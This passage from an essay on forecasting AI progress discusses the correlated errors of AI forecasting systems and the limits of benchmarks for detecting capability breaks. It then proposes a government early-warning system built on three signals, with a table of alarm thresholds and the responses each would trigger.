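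The benchmark provides less evidence about breaks. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute planned a new round for the autumn of 2026. AI systems also see the market price when they answer market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, as of August, none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price. A system that mostly repeats the market's forecast is accurate but gives no earlier warning than the market. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". People who rely on a long-run average are also backward looking, and the benchmark doesn't test either group on breaks in particular.

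The larger risk is that AI systems make the same mistakes as each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on people. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that above 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people are equivalent to about 3.6.

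The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters always answered close to 50%, their errors would have a correlation near 1 even if their small deviations from 50% were unrelated. The models are also old, and they answered without searching for news.

Newer models' forecasts still overlap a lot. Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 questions and looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among them. The best combination used two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out worsened the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened the score by less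 than 0.1 points. The sample is small and the researchers chose the combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the order of these effects deserves more weight than their exact sizes.

Adding weak forecasters doesn't help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals. Instructions can also give bots the same prior. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That advice is sensible for most questions, but it could make dozens of bots slow to recognise the same abrupt change.

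### A warning system for AI

A government office could combine these methods in a small system, starting with about ten questions whose wording never changes. It would ask forecasters to answer each question for three months and two years ahead. The questions might cover the longest task length METR will have reported by then, the best score on a test whose questions have never been public, and the share of code changes at a large AI company that need no human help. Questions about jobs or economic growth should stay separate, because a jump in AI capability may take years to affect either.

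About 50 specialists would each give a forecast every month, along with a guess at the panel's average, and would confirm any forecast they leave unchanged. AI systems from at least three developers would give forecasts every week. Some of these systems should receive neither market prices nor an instruction to favour the status quo, so that they don't all share the same starting point.

The office would watch for three signals and fix the thresholds in advance:

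- **Results:** the change-point calculation gives a break in measured capabilities a probability above 50%.
- **Forecasts:** the panel's recency-weighted forecast, after half the usual lag correction, moves outside the range it gave three months earlier.
- **Work:** internal company data show AI taking over tasks much faster than in the previous year.

The table assumes that each signal has the error rates used above, that the signals fail independently, and that a break has a 2% chance of occurring each month.

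| Signals in the same month | Chance of a real break | Share of breaks caught | Alarms in ten years | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 7% | 99% | 34 | Survey the panel again within a week and repeat the test with new questions |
| At least two | 40% | 90% | 5 | Ask companies for internal evidence and begin preparations that are easy to reverse |
| All three | 91% | 51% | 1 | Consider costly measures, such as new limits on deployment |

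The office should start to act before all three signals appear, because waiting for all of them would miss half the breaks. But it shouldn't take drastic action on only one signal, because that would mean a false alarm every few months. Each alarm should expire if the follow-up tests don't support it.

The signals won't be fully independent, because panelists read the same benchmark results that the first signal is based on. Agreement between two signals is therefore weaker evidence than the table implies. The company data are the best check on leaked test questions but the hardest to get, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show.

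METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, came just before LEAP's spring survey closed. AI systems could have updated their forecasts the same day, and an office with these rules could have asked the panel again within a week.

If a real break has a 2% chance of occurring each month, about two would occur in ten years, which is too few to show whether the thresholds are right. The office could instead run the rules on older records, such as the 38 trends that AI Impacts collected, and count the false alarms.
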